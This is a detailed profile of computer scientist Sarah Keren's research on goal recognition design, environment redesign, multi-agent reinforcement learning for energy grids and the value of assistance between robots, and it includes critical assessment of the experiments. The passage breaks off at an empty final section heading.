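# Sarah Keren and her research on goal recognition and multi-agent collaboration

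## Career, laboratory and stated aims

Sarah Keren is a computer scientist who heads the Collaborative AI and Robotics (CLAIR) lab at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, Israel. She studies how robots, programs and people can work together in a shared setting. Her best-known contribution is goal recognition design, which she introduced with Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas in 2014. It involves changing a setting so that an observer can tell sooner what someone in it is trying to do. She later studied when one robot should help another and what agents should tell each other.

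An agent is a person, robot or program that acts in a setting to reach a goal, such as a shopper who wants milk from a supermarket. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of those actions, say one unit for each step walked. An optimal agent always reaches its goal at the lowest possible cost, so an optimal shopper takes the shortest route to the milk. Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions, as when a clerk sees the shopper turn left at the entrance and tries to work out whether they want milk or bread. Reinforcement learning suits a shopper who does not know the shop. The agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and over many trips comes to favour the actions that earn the most in total.

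### Education and appointments

Keren earned a bachelor's degree in information systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University in 2003, then a master's (2012) and a doctorate (2018) in information management engineering at the Technion, according to her Technion profile page, *Assistant Prof. Sarah Keren*. Gal and Karpas supervised both Technion degrees. From 2018 to 2020 she was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, under Barbara Grosz and David Parkes. She spent a third postdoctoral year jointly at Harvard and at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, under Jeffrey Rosenschein at the latter. She then joined the Technion's computer science faculty, which welcomed her in an October 2021 notice, *Dr. Sarah Keren Joins CS*.

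Sarah Keren's publications, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, shift in subject around her Harvard years. Up to 2019, nearly all her research papers were on goal recognition design, privacy in planning, or the redesign of environments, and she wrote them mostly with Gal and Karpas. From 2020 she published papers with Parkes and Grosz on agents with incomplete information about their environment, and soon afterwards papers with Rosenschein on multi-agent reinforcement learning. These newer subjects became much of the CLAIR lab's research programme.

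Keren received honourable mentions from the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the field's specialist meeting, for best paper in 2014 and best dissertation in 2020. The only ICAPS 2014 paper under her name in dblp is the one that introduced goal recognition design. Schmidt Sciences' *Sarah Keren* also lists two Israeli postdoctoral awards for women, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt award and a Weizmann Institute award. Schmidt Sciences dates its own award to 2016, two years before her doctorate. The organisers' list for Technion's *Winter 25-26 AI & Robotics seminar* gives her current rank as assistant professor, which the Technion also calls senior lecturer.

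### The case for changing the setting

In *Better Environments for Better AI*, Keren proposes improving the environment in which an AI agent works, whereas most AI research tries to improve the agent. Her methods assess what agents can and cannot do in a given environment, then search for the changes to it that best make up for their weaknesses. The one-page paper was written for the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and a seven-page version appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2024.

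The general problem consists of an initial setting, a description of the human or artificial agents active in it, a list of changes the designer may make, and an objective to maximise. A designer might make a physical change, such as moving a shelf, but could also change what the agents know by putting up a sign, or how they deal with one another by introducing a queue. In one project the objective is to expose agents' goals early, and in another it is to help agents perform well.

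The best set of changes is hard to find because there are many possible designs and each one takes work to check. If a shop manager may remove any combination of 20 shelves, there are 2²⁰ possible designs, or 1,048,576. To tell whether a design helps, the manager has to work out how shoppers would behave in the altered shop. With robots whose actions sometimes fail, or agents that must relearn their behaviour, checking a single design may itself take a long computation.

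Keren treats design as a state-space search that starts from the unaltered setting and adds one change at a time. A heuristic, or quick estimate, rates how good the result could become with further changes. The estimate must be admissible, meaning that it never underestimates a design's potential. Suppose a store manager already has a layout that saves the average shopper 30 steps, and the estimate for every layout that leaves the freezer in place is 25. The manager can discard all of those layouts unexamined and still be certain of finding the best one.

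One way to get an optimistic estimate is to imagine a change more generous than any on the list, such as clearing the whole floor. Removing an obstacle never makes an optimal shopper walk further, so removing particular shelves can't save more walking than clearing the floor would. But this reasoning depends on the objective. If the manager wants the clerk to recognise errands early, an empty floor could be the worst layout, because shelves and aisles make shoppers for milk and shoppers for bread take different routes. An estimate that is safe for one purpose can make the search discard the best design for another, which is why Keren emphasises specifying the conditions under which heuristics remain admissible.

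She developed the approach with Shlomo Zilberstein, Luis Enrique Pineda, Gal and Karpas. Their paper at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, is about finding the changes to an environment that most improve what agents can achieve in it when an action can have more than one outcome. *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, presented at ICAPS in 2019, focuses on how to search for such changes.

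Keren calls the approach novel. This is a fair description of the automated search over many kinds of change, but less so of the underlying idea. Economists have long practised mechanism design, in which one sets the rules of an auction or a market so that self-interested participants produce a good collective result, and her own later work on electricity borrows from it. The approach also relies on the designer's description of the agents. If that description is wrong, the designer will get the best setting for the agents described rather than the real ones. The 2023 paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments, so the case for the programme rests on the separate projects.

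Keren's stated long-term aim is to use automated design to promote collaboration among agents and to improve how robots and machines interact with people. She writes that she has so far treated the design objectives one at a time, and that she wants a general framework that can combine several. She also wants the designs to include an explanation that helps people understand "their nature and necessity". General web searches in English and Hebrew found no statement by her on AI safety, AI risk or regulation, but they did not cover news archives or the signatories of open letters.

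### The CLAIR lab

The lab belongs to the Technion's Center for Intelligent Systems, which says its mission is to study how automated agents collaborate with each other and with people, and the theory of using AI to design systems that collaborate well. The lab tests its ideas on simulated agents and physical robots.

Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists three master's theses supervised by Keren. Two, by Adi Amuzig and Mohammad Masarwy (both 2024), concern the value of assistance, an estimate of how much a given act of help would improve a robot's expected performance. Amuzig applied it to mobile robots and Masarwy to grasping. Amuzig tied for first place in the poster competition at the computer science faculty's 2022 research day, according to Technion's *News & Events*.

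Guy Azran's thesis (2023) addresses a different weakness, which is that learning agents have difficulty applying what they learned on one task to the next. Azran used reward machines, which are small diagrams of a task's stages, the events that move the agent between them and the reward for each move. The diagrams for "fetch the milk, then pay, then leave" and "fetch the bread, then pay, then leave" share most of their parts. An agent that plans over the diagram before acting can reuse those parts when the errand changes, while an agent that learned only which way to turn at each shelf has to start again. Azran published the work at the 2024 AAAI conference with Keren, Mohamad Danesh and Stefano Albrecht of the University of Edinburgh.

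Albrecht is one of several regular collaborators outside the Technion. Keren has written with Sara Bernardini on agents that lack information, with William Yeoh on goal recognition design, with Sarath Sreedharan on making robots' behaviour easier for people to interpret, and with Matthias Gerstgrasser on learning agents that share their experience.

Technion lists three current projects for Keren. The broadest, Design for Collaboration, studies how to change an environment so that agents with different abilities can more easily work together on tasks that were not specified in advance. It also aims to provide guarantees on the quality of the resulting designs. The abstract of *Better Environments for Better AI*, a University of Edinburgh seminar talk, describes a harder version in which each agent is self-interested and uses reinforcement learning, so the designer has to give the agents an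 incentive to cooperate.

Robots in the market of information and skills trade services, such as carrying something or going to look behind a door. The price of a service depends on what each robot is trying to do, what it can sense and reach, and whether it can ask for help. A market doesn't need a central controller that knows everything, and the team can keep going if one member fails. The trade in information builds on Keren's work on helpful information sharing, which seeks the least one must reveal to a robot to guarantee that it can reach its goal.

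The last project combines task planning with motion planning. Roboticists usually separate the two, with one program deciding the order of the steps (open the box, put in the book, close the box) and another computing how the arm moves in each. This is inefficient in packing or cooking, because where the arm puts the first item determines whether the second will fit. Keren's group wants each kind of planning to account for the other, especially where several robots share the space.

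### Energy networks

The lab's most applied work concerns electricity. A national grid once had relatively few power stations and many passive customers. Now a house may have solar panels, a battery and an electric car, and may buy or sell power from hour to hour. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (Keren, Essayeh and colleagues, 2024) surveys what learning agents could contribute to such networks. Keren's co-authors came from Nottingham Trent, Edinburgh and Oxford.

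They sort the problems by point of view. A household wants to schedule its appliances and battery cheaply without giving up comfort. A network operator wants to keep voltage and frequency within limits. A market designer wants trading rules that keep supply and demand in balance even when participants pursue their own profit. The problems interfere with each other because a price set to correct an imbalance changes consumption and may cause another imbalance.

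The usual mathematical model for this is the stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings it the most reward. This is harder than learning alone because the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. It is also unclear which agent's action led to a given reward.

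Keren and colleagues write that researchers in the field define problems inconsistently, which prevents comparison, and test methods on small cases under strong simplifying assumptions. They also say that real data are scarce and that no standard simulator covers both the physics of a power network and the behaviour of its market. By their account, most of the work so far comes from power engineers who use existing learning methods without adapting them, while AI researchers generally lack the knowledge of grids to help.

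The lab has since built the kind of simulator that was missing, called Energy-Net, and describes it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026). It came out of a collaboration with NOGA, which operates Israel's grid and funded the study. One part of the program computes the physics. The operator and the customers are separate learning agents that can affect the grid only through means such as prices and production orders.

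A simulated day has 48 half-hour steps. The operator begins by fixing a production schedule from forecast demand. At each step the actual demand becomes known, customers with batteries or solar panels buy or sell, and the operator makes up any shortage from reserve plants, which are quick to start but expensive and polluting. During training the operator receives, at each step, the reward

R = −(C_dispatch + C_online) − ηₒ · max(0, Δ − D)² − ηᵤ · max(0, D − Δ)²

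Here Δ is scheduled production and D is actual demand. The first bracket is the money spent on the schedule and on corrections to it. The other two terms penalise producing too much (weighted by ηₒ) and too little (weighted by ηᵤ). Because the gap is squared, one large miss is penalised more than several small ones.

This is recognisably environment design, because the operator can change the prices a household faces but cannot instruct it to charge its battery at noon. Levy and colleagues compared linear prices with a quadratic scheme in which the price per unit rises steeply for large purchases and the bonus for selling tapers off.

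The results were mixed. An operator that learned its own schedule used more reserve power than a baseline that scheduled the average forecast. When customers had storage, quadratic pricing cut the use of reserves substantially but raised total demand because of battery activity; linear pricing did the opposite. When customers could also generate power, they traded less with the grid, and total demand fell under quadratic pricing. The operator had difficulty adapting its schedule and prices to make full use of the power customers could supply.

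The comparison with the baseline needs some care because demand in the experiments barely varied. It followed a normal distribution around 7,200 megawatt-hours with a spread of at most 10, or under 0.2 per cent. The average forecast is therefore almost exactly right, and a learning operator can hardly improve on it. A real grid on a hot afternoon would be a better test of both the forecast and the operator. The authors conclude that coordinated pricing can reduce reserve requirements and carbon intensity, and the part about reserves holds in their experiments for the quadratic scheme. They acknowledge that modest forecasting errors could cause shortfalls or surpluses under the learned policies, and that a working grid would need a different, layered architecture.

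*Comparing Traditional and Reinforcement-Learning Methods for Energy Storage Control* (Ginzburg, Segev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether to use learning at all. The researchers ask how much performance an operator of a very small grid, with one load, one solar source and one storage device, gives up by using a learned policy where a traditional method could compute the optimal control for that case. They start with an ideal battery and convex costs, where each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before, and then consider batteries that lose energy. On a grid this small, the traditional optimum provides a benchmark for the learned policy, but no such benchmark is available for a national market full of strategic customers.

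## Designing settings that reveal an agent's goal early

In the energy simulations, an operator sets prices to make a grid run better. Goal recognition design instead helps an observer recognize an agent's goal. The designer works before any agent has begun to move, and so has to consider every route an agent might take.

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how long an agent's goal can stay unclear in a given setting, and which changes to the setting would shorten that time the most. Their running example is an airport where security staff want to know early whether a passenger is heading for a domestic or an international flight.

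### Worst-case distinctiveness

The departure hall can be treated as a five-by-five grid of squares. Passengers enter at the middle of the near side. The domestic gate is in the far left corner and the international gate is in the far right. Passengers move one square at a time and never diagonally, so each gate is six steps away, four forward and two to the side, in any order.

A passenger who walks straight ahead gives nothing away, because both gates have shortest routes that begin like that. Keren and colleagues call a path non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal plan for at least two different goals. The worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such path:

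wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive paths π

Here |π| is the number of steps in the path. In the airport, wcd is 4 because after four steps forward the passenger reaches the far wall and has to turn. A wcd of 0 means the first step reveals the goal. Any beginning of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive, so a goal that has become clear stays clear. After more than wcd steps, at most one goal on the list fits what the observer has seen.

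A single barrier directly in front of the entrance cuts wcd from 4 to 0. Passengers now have to turn left or right at once, but they still need only six steps because they make their sideways moves first. Keren and colleagues require that no redesign lengthen the shortest route to any goal. Among the designs with the lowest wcd, they prefer the one that removes the fewest actions.

The 2014 model assumes that agents are optimal, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that both the agent and the observer see everything that happens. The authors chose these assumptions to keep the first version simple and left the harder cases to later work.

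The model also needs a complete list of possible goals. Suppose the designer leaves out a café in the middle of the far wall. With the barrier in place, a customer walks six steps to the café instead of four, and an observer who sees them turn left wrongly concludes that they want a domestic flight. Adding the café to the list corrects the inference, but the single barrier then breaks the rule about route lengths. The designer has to leave the way ahead open and stop gate passengers from turning off it later, which on this grid means blocking eight moves instead of one.

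### Computing wcd with latest-split

Keren and colleagues used a breadth-first search as a baseline for computing wcd. It builds up the possible paths step by step and drops each one as soon as it fits only one goal. This is slow because the search must solve new planning problems for every path it examines. Their faster method, latest-split, reduces the calculation to a single planning problem for each pair of goals, which standard planning software can solve.

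The wcd can be calculated by finding the joint plan with the lowest total weight for two imaginary passengers who enter together, one bound for each gate. Each passenger's step normally has a weight of 1, but a step they take together has a combined weight of 2 − ε instead of 2, where ε is a small reduction. Once they split up, the reduction no longer applies for the rest of the way. The lowest-weight plan therefore keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the number of steps they take together is the wcd.

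With a discount of 0.1, the passengers' total is 6 + 6 = 12 if they split up at the entrance. If they take four steps forward together and then two each alone, the total is 4 × 1.9 + 2 + 2 = 11.6. A fifth joint step, to the right, would earn another 0.1 discount but take the domestic passenger the wrong way, raising the total to 5 × 1.9 + 1 + 3 = 13.5. The plan with the lowest total has four joint steps, so wcd is 4.

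The discount has to be too small to make a detour worthwhile. The passengers can share at most six steps, so they save at most 6ε, while a detour costs at least 1. Therefore, ε must be less than 1/6.

A different building shows how a discount above that limit can produce the wrong wcd. Both goals are again six steps away, but their shortest routes separate at the door, so the true wcd is 0. The second passenger could also follow the first to the first goal and then take one more step to their own, for a total of seven. With a discount of 0.2, that plan costs 6 × 1.8 + 1 = 11.8, less than the 12 for two separate shortest routes, so the program would report a wcd of 6. With a discount of 0.1, the shared plan costs 12.4, so the passengers separate at the door and the program reports the correct wcd of 0.

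If there are more than two goals, the program runs latest-split on every pair and takes the largest result. Ten goals make 45 pairs.

### Choosing what to remove

The next task is to find the best set of actions to remove. As with the shop's shelves, checking every set soon becomes impractical. The five-by-five hall has 80 possible moves between neighbouring squares, which make 82,160 sets of three.

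Pruned-reduce, the method Keren and colleagues propose, starts from the joint plan that latest-split found. As long as both passengers can still carry out that plan, their goals stay unclear for just as long as before, so the program only tries removing actions the plan uses. In the airport, the plan contains eight moves, four shared and two more for each passenger. The program tries removing each one and calculates the new wcd. It then repeats the process from each new joint plan, adding one removal at a time. If a removal lengthens a shortest route, the program abandons that line of search, since removing more actions can't shorten the route again. The barrier at the entrance corresponds to removing the first shared move.

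The pseudocode printed in 2014 contains a slip. It sets the best wcd found so far to 0 and records a design only if its wcd is lower, which is impossible. The starting value should be the wcd of the original setting. The corresponding algorithm in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) starts from infinity, which also works.

The 2019 paper also sets out when the shortcut is safe. The main condition is that a change may eliminate non-distinctive paths but never create new ones. Removing actions meets this condition only because of the rule about shortest routes. If a barrier made the best route to a gate longer, passengers would switch to routes they had avoided, which might overlap with routes to the other gate.

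Keren and colleagues tested the 2014 methods on 710 problems from four standard planning domains, limiting each run to 30 minutes. In two of the domains, the agent moves around a grid. In logistics it delivers packages, and in block-words it stacks lettered blocks to spell a word.

| Domain | Problems | Breadth-first search, average seconds | Latest-split, average seconds | Share of problems where pruned-reduce lowered wcd | Average reduction in steps |
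|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 21% | 3.45 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 163 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 220 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 14% | 3.46 |
| Block-words | 233 | 45.6 | 1.9 | 9% | 1 |

Latest-split was about twice as fast as breadth-first search in logistics and about 50 times as fast in grid navigation. Redesign reduced wcd in only about a fifth of the problems, weighted by domain size. The time limit accounts for some of the failures, especially in block-words, where pruned-reduce finished only 63 per cent of its searches. But in grid navigation it finished 95 per cent, and most of those still found no improvement. In one IPC-Grid+ problem, blocking a single move was enough to cut wcd from 4 to 0.

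The success rate depends heavily on the problems. In 2019 Keren and colleagues tested new problems from the same four domains, each with two possible goals and at most four changes. Removing actions lowered wcd in 40 to 67 per cent of these problems, although the average reduction was only between 0.43 and 1.34 steps. When the observer could see everything, removing actions never helped in two other domains, spacecraft maintenance and intrusion detection, even though the researchers had named intrusion detection as an application from the start.

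Keren and colleagues acknowledge that removing actions requires some control over what the agent can do. An airport can put up barriers and a game studio can lock a door in a virtual building, but a person watching a public street usually has no such control. The redesign also still places some burden on the agent. Because of the rule about route lengths, a passenger in the redesigned hall walks no further than before, but has fewer routes to choose from.

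### Agents that wander or mislead

Real passengers stop, wander and change their minds, so Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, gave each agent a budget of extra steps beyond the shortest route. An agent might use these steps because it does not know the building well, or to mislead the observer. In the version with deception, the observer is especially interested in one goal, and an agent heading there follows an optimal route to another goal for as long as its budget allows.

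The two imagined passengers of latest-split can still be used, but each now has a clock that makes them take exactly as many steps as the shortest route plus the budget, counting any idle steps after arrival. The discount can therefore no longer lead them to take a route that exceeds the budget.

The single barrier at the airport no longer helps if passengers can take as few as two extra steps. A passenger can turn left at the entrance, walk four steps forward and then step right, reaching the middle of the far wall after six steps. Each gate is two steps from there, and the total of eight is within the limit for either one. The wcd is 6 with or without the barrier, and it takes three barriers to reduce it to 0.

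In the 2015 experiments, wcd rose steadily as the agents' budgets for extra steps grew. With a budget of four extra steps per agent and at most four removals (two of each in logistics), redesign still lowered wcd in 35 per cent of block-words problems, 42 per cent in grid navigation, 61 per cent in IPC-Grid+ and 87 per cent in logistics. These figures are hard to compare with those of 2014, though they look better, because the 2015 problems had only two goals each and the logistics ones were smaller.

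### Observers that miss things

An observer that cannot see all of an agent's actions may fail to recognise its goal, even when those actions fit no other goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, use a delivery truck to show how large this effect can be. The truck starts at depot 1, where parcels A and B are waiting, and parcel C is at depot 2. The truck's job is either to take A to depot 2 and both B and C to depot 3, or to take A to depot 3 and C to depot 1.

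Both jobs require the driver to load A. If the observer sees everything, wcd is 1, since the next action is either to load B or to drive off. If the observer can see the truck moving but not the loading and unloading, both jobs look the same from depot 1 to depot 2 to depot 3, and only a drive back to depot 1 reveals the second job. The driver can then complete all eight actions of the first job without revealing which job it was, so wcd is 8. A single sensor on parcel B brings it back to 1.

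Adding sensors avoids the objection about restricting the agent's options, because the agent can still act as before. In all eight domains of the 2019 tests with some hidden actions, adding sensors lowered wcd in a larger share of problems than removing actions did. In intrusion detection, adding sensors lowered it in 71 per cent of problems, while removing actions lowered it in none.

Revealing goals early reduces privacy, because a sensor that reveals a burglar's target sooner also reveals where anyone else who walks past is going. The same analysis can also help the person being watched. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) shows how agents can hide their goals from an observer with imperfect sensors by following paths that could lead to several goals. The best path for an agent that wants to keep its goal private is the one that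 determines wcd, which is the observer's worst case.

### Unpredictable actions and active observers

An agent's moves are weaker evidence of its goal when its actions can misfire. In a 2020 survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas describe an agent in the airport that reaches its intended square only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lands in a neighbouring one, so a move to the right no longer proves that it wants the gate on the right. Christabel Wayllace, William Yeoh and their co-authors adapted goal recognition design to such cases by measuring the largest expected cost an agent can incur before its goal is clear.

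*Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, by Wayllace, Keren and colleagues (2020), covers settings where actions have unpredictable outcomes and the observer has poor sensors. Wayllace and Yeoh's *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (2022) also allows the agent a fixed number of suboptimal actions.

These designers all finish their work before the agent arrives. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) let the observer intervene while the agent is moving, as an airport official might close a corridor after seeing a passenger's first few steps. They identify weaknesses in the existing measures and propose one better suited to interventions over time. They place the problem between passive recognition, where the observer only watches, and a two-player game, where each side plans against the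 other.

### Learning from how people move

A budget of extra steps describes human behaviour only crudely, because people depart from the best route in regular ways. The older methods also have to recompute wcd for each design they consider, which takes too long in large settings. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), by Kasumba, Yu and colleagues including Keren and Yeoh, addresses both problems.

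They first train a neural network to predict wcd from a picture of the layout. For each type of agent, they generate random grids, simulate the agent's route to each goal and count how many opening moves the routes share. They generated 150,000 such grids, using 80 per cent to train the network and the rest to check its predictions. On 13 by 13 grids with optimal agents, the network's mean squared error was about 0.18, so it was typically off by around 0.4 of a step.

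This measure is weaker than the 2014 wcd because the simulated agent takes only one route to each goal, while the wcd takes the worst case over every shortest route. For example, if the simulated passenger always moved sideways first, the unaltered airport would score 0 instead of 4.

The second stage searches for a better layout by reducing the quantity

L = wcd(w′, h) + Σᵢ λᵢ (cᵢ(w, w′) − Bᵢ)

Here w is the original layout, w′ the altered one and h the model of the agent's behaviour. For each type of change i, such as blocking or unblocking a square, cᵢ measures the changes made, Bᵢ is the limit on cᵢ and λᵢ is the weight of the penalty for changes. A larger λᵢ leads to fewer changes.

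The predictor is a neural network, so the program can compute a gradient, which estimates how much changing each square would affect L. The program makes the most promising change, or the next best if that one is impossible, and repeats until it finds no further improvement.

On six-by-six grids with optimal agents, the new method reduced wcd about as well as the older methods. It took 0.2 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for exhaustive search. On 13-by-13 grids, exhaustive search and pruned-reduce finished no layouts within an hour. The new method also did better there than greedy searches, which make the best single change at each step. It also worked in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where the goals are recipes and the designer can move the ingredients and equipment.

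Another test used agents with a strong bias towards the present. They weighted a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + 8t), so a reward one step away counted for a ninth of an immediate one, and small rewards along the way could lead them off the direct route. The method beat the greedy searches in this test too.

Kasumba and colleagues then studied people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, each participant played 15 games in which they walked to a goal on a six-by-six grid. A network trained on about 70,000 of these moves correctly predicted new participants' next moves 84 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a model that assumed people take the shortest route. Kasumba and colleagues take this as evidence that people are far from optimal, though some of the gap may come from people choosing a different but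 equally short route from the one the model predicted.

In the second experiment, they generated 30 layouts and prepared four versions of each: the original, a greedy redesign, and two redesigns by their own method, one for optimal agents and one for the learned model of human behaviour. Each participant saw only one version of the layouts and walked to one of two goals. The main text gives 200 participants for each experiment, but the appendix gives 200 in total.

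The researchers counted how many actions overlapped between participants who had different goals in the same layout. The redesigns based on the human model generally produced the least overlap. They also made it easiest for a standard inference program to identify a participant's goal from the first part of their route. The overlap count is stronger evidence, because the inference program relied on the same model of human behaviour that guided the redesign.

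According to Kasumba and colleagues, these were the first experiments to test this kind of redesign on people. The conditions were favourable, since participants saw only their own goal, with the other shown as a blocked square, and so had little reason or opportunity to mislead anyone. The designer could also make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, without having to preserve the length of the shortest routes. A building manager would rarely have that much freedom, and the people in the building might object to the result.

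The method also assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the training data. People who use a building every day may change their habits after a redesign, and the model would then need new data. Kasumba and colleagues warn that more accurate models of people raise privacy concerns and could assist unethical surveillance.

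## Estimating when one robot should help another

A robot that has worked out what a teammate is trying to do may be able to help. But helping usually takes time away from the robot's own task, and it may get only one chance to help. For example, a drone with enough battery for a single flight has to choose which of two lost ground robots to fly to, and where on that robot's route to meet it.

Simple rules for deciding which robot should help often fail to pick the best one. In a simulation described in *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025), a pallet blocks a robot's path and one of six forklifts, each with two jobs of its own, has to move it. The nearest forklift was the best choice in only 42 per cent of 100 trials, and the first forklift to offer was the best choice in only 25 per cent.

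Keren and her students instead estimate the value of assistance, or VOA:

VOA = expected cost without help − expected cost with help

The expected cost is the average cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If a task is described in rewards instead of costs, the order of subtraction is reversed.

In an invented example, help would cut robot A's expected cost from 30 to 22 and robot B's from 18 to 15, and each act of help costs 2. VOA is 8 for A and 3 for B, so the net benefit is 6 for A and 1 for B. A helper that can make only one trip should go to A. If it can make two, it should also help B, but not if each act of help costs 4.

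VOA derives from the value of information, which R. A. Howard formulated in 1966. This is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do after learning something. A weather forecast has no value to someone who will carry an umbrella regardless. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that the expected value of information is never negative for an agent that makes the best use of what it learns, because the agent can always ignore it. VOA also covers physical help, such as carrying a robot back to its route.

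### Robots that lose track of where they are

*Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren, 2023) considers a robot that has to follow a planned path using only its internal sensors. The robot knows where it starts, but each movement is slightly off and the errors add up. The paper models the robot's location as a normal distribution centred on the planned position, with a variance that grows as the robot moves.

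In their simulations the robot moves one metre per step, and each step adds 0.2 to the variance in each direction. After 60 steps the variance is 12, so the robot is typically about 3.5 metres off in each direction.

How much this matters depends on the surroundings. A cost map gives the cost of being at each point, with high values for dangerous areas, say. The expected cost of the path from the point of help τ to the end is

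C = ∫ ∫ P(X(t) = x) · M(x) dx dt, for t from τ to 1

Here t is the fraction of the path completed, X(t) is the robot's uncertain location and M(x) is the cost of being at x. VOA is the cost without help minus the cost with help. The cost of the path before τ cancels because help cannot change it.

Amuzig and colleagues distinguish two forms of help. In relocation, the helper takes the robot to where it should be, which removes all the uncertainty built up so far. If this happens after 40 steps, the variance at step 60 is 4 instead of 12. In localization, the helper only tells the robot where it is, and the robot has to return on its own. If it is five metres off, the return takes five steps and adds 1 to the variance, making it 5 at step 60. The calculation also has to account for the detour, so it averages over all the places the robot might be starting back from.

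Help is less useful when little uncertainty has built up or little of the path remains. If cost rose in proportion to variance everywhere, relocation would be most valuable halfway along the path. On a real map, the best moment might be just before a dangerous stretch. VOA can even be negative here, because the robot is committed to its path. If that path runs through a high-cost strip, a robot that drifts off course may do better than one that a helper has put back on the path.

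To test the estimates, the researchers generated 100 random cost maps, each with a straight path and 15 places where help was possible. For relocation, they ran 1,000 pairs of journeys for each place, one assisted and one not, and compared the average saving with VOA. VOA ranked the place with the largest saving first in 60 per cent of cases and in the top three in 92 per cent. Picking three places at random would include the best one 20 per cent of the time. Several places were often nearly as good as the best, so choosing the wrong one usually made little difference. The estimates also stayed close to the measured savings when the calculation used an error rate up to 25 per cent too high or too low. Simulations of localization gave similar results.

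In the laboratory, a small wheeled robot followed a six-metre path 47 times without help and 108 times with it. The helper was a person, who put the robot back on its path by hand at one of four waypoints. The researchers then combined the recorded movements with 1,000 random cost maps. VOA was within one standard deviation of the measured saving in 3,999 of the 4,000 combinations of map and waypoint.

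That test is looser than it sounds, because even a poor estimate can fall within one standard deviation if the saving varies a lot from run to run. The 4,000 cases also reuse the same 155 journeys, and the costs were imaginary. The simulations are better evidence that VOA can rank the places to help. Neither experiment tested the choice between teammates. Amuzig and colleagues say this would first require putting the values on a common scale, for example by adjusting for path length. The experiments also left out the helper's own costs.

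Many robots can replan instead of sticking to a fixed path. *Estimating Value of Localization Assistance for Path-Planning Robots* adapts VOA to these robots by sampling places where the robot might be and computing a plan from each. If the plans differ greatly in length, knowing the true location is probably worth a lot. Two robots can therefore be equally uncertain about their positions and still differ in how much they need help. An obstacle is a hazard to a robot that can't sense it, but a robot that can sense it can use it as a landmark.

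### An extra look before grasping

*Value of Assistance for Grasping* (Masarwy, Goshen and colleagues, 2023) considers help in the form of an observation. A robot arm with no working sensor has dropped an object. The arm knows the object's shape but not its pose, meaning its position and which way up it lies. A second robot can look from one of several viewpoints and send the arm what it sees.

The arm assigns a probability to each possible pose and chooses the grasp with the best average chance of success under this belief. An observation makes poses that would produce such a reading more probable, which may change the grasp. For each viewpoint, the helper predicts the readings it might get, how the arm would update its belief, and which grasp the arm would then choose. VOA is the expected increase in the probability of success.

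Suppose a mug is equally likely to be upright or on its side. A grasp from above succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the mug is upright and 20 per cent if it is on its side. A grasp from the side succeeds 20 per cent of the time if the mug is upright and 80 per cent if it is on its side. Without help, the arm should grasp from above, with a 55 per cent chance of success. A view that reveals the pose raises this to 85 per cent, so its VOA is 0.30. A view that reveals only the mug's colour has a VOA of 0, since the arm would choose the same grasp.

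Masarwy and colleagues tested the method on five objects, in simulation and with real robot arms. The helper used either a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, or a depth camera. Its predictions of the lidar readings were good in the laboratory, where the average error for one object, a holder, was under 4 millimetres from every viewpoint. In simulation, however, the lidar could not detect two of the objects. The camera predictions were worse, partly because bright light reflected off shiny surfaces.

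For each sensor, the researchers tried three ways of updating the belief. The table gives the average increase in the probability of a successful grasp in the laboratory when the helper chose the viewpoint with the highest VOA.

| Object | Lidar, range over three update methods | Camera, best update method |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Marker pen | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Computer mouse | 0.00 | 0.04 |
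| Cup | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Flask | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The lidar gave no benefit for the mouse because the arm's first choice of grasp was already the best for nearly every pose. The other two camera methods gave no benefit for any object because they compared outlines, which barely differ between some poses when the object is small in the picture. Whether a picture is useful therefore depends on how the teammate interprets it, and the helper has to take this into account.

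These gains compare help with no help. It is harder to tell whether VOA picks a better viewpoint than a random choice would, because the paper defines that comparison inconsistently. The formula is a ratio, and all the reported values are below 1, which would mean that VOA did worse than random. The text describes a difference, in which case the positive values favour VOA. The values seem more likely to be differences.

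### Moving obstacles for a teammate

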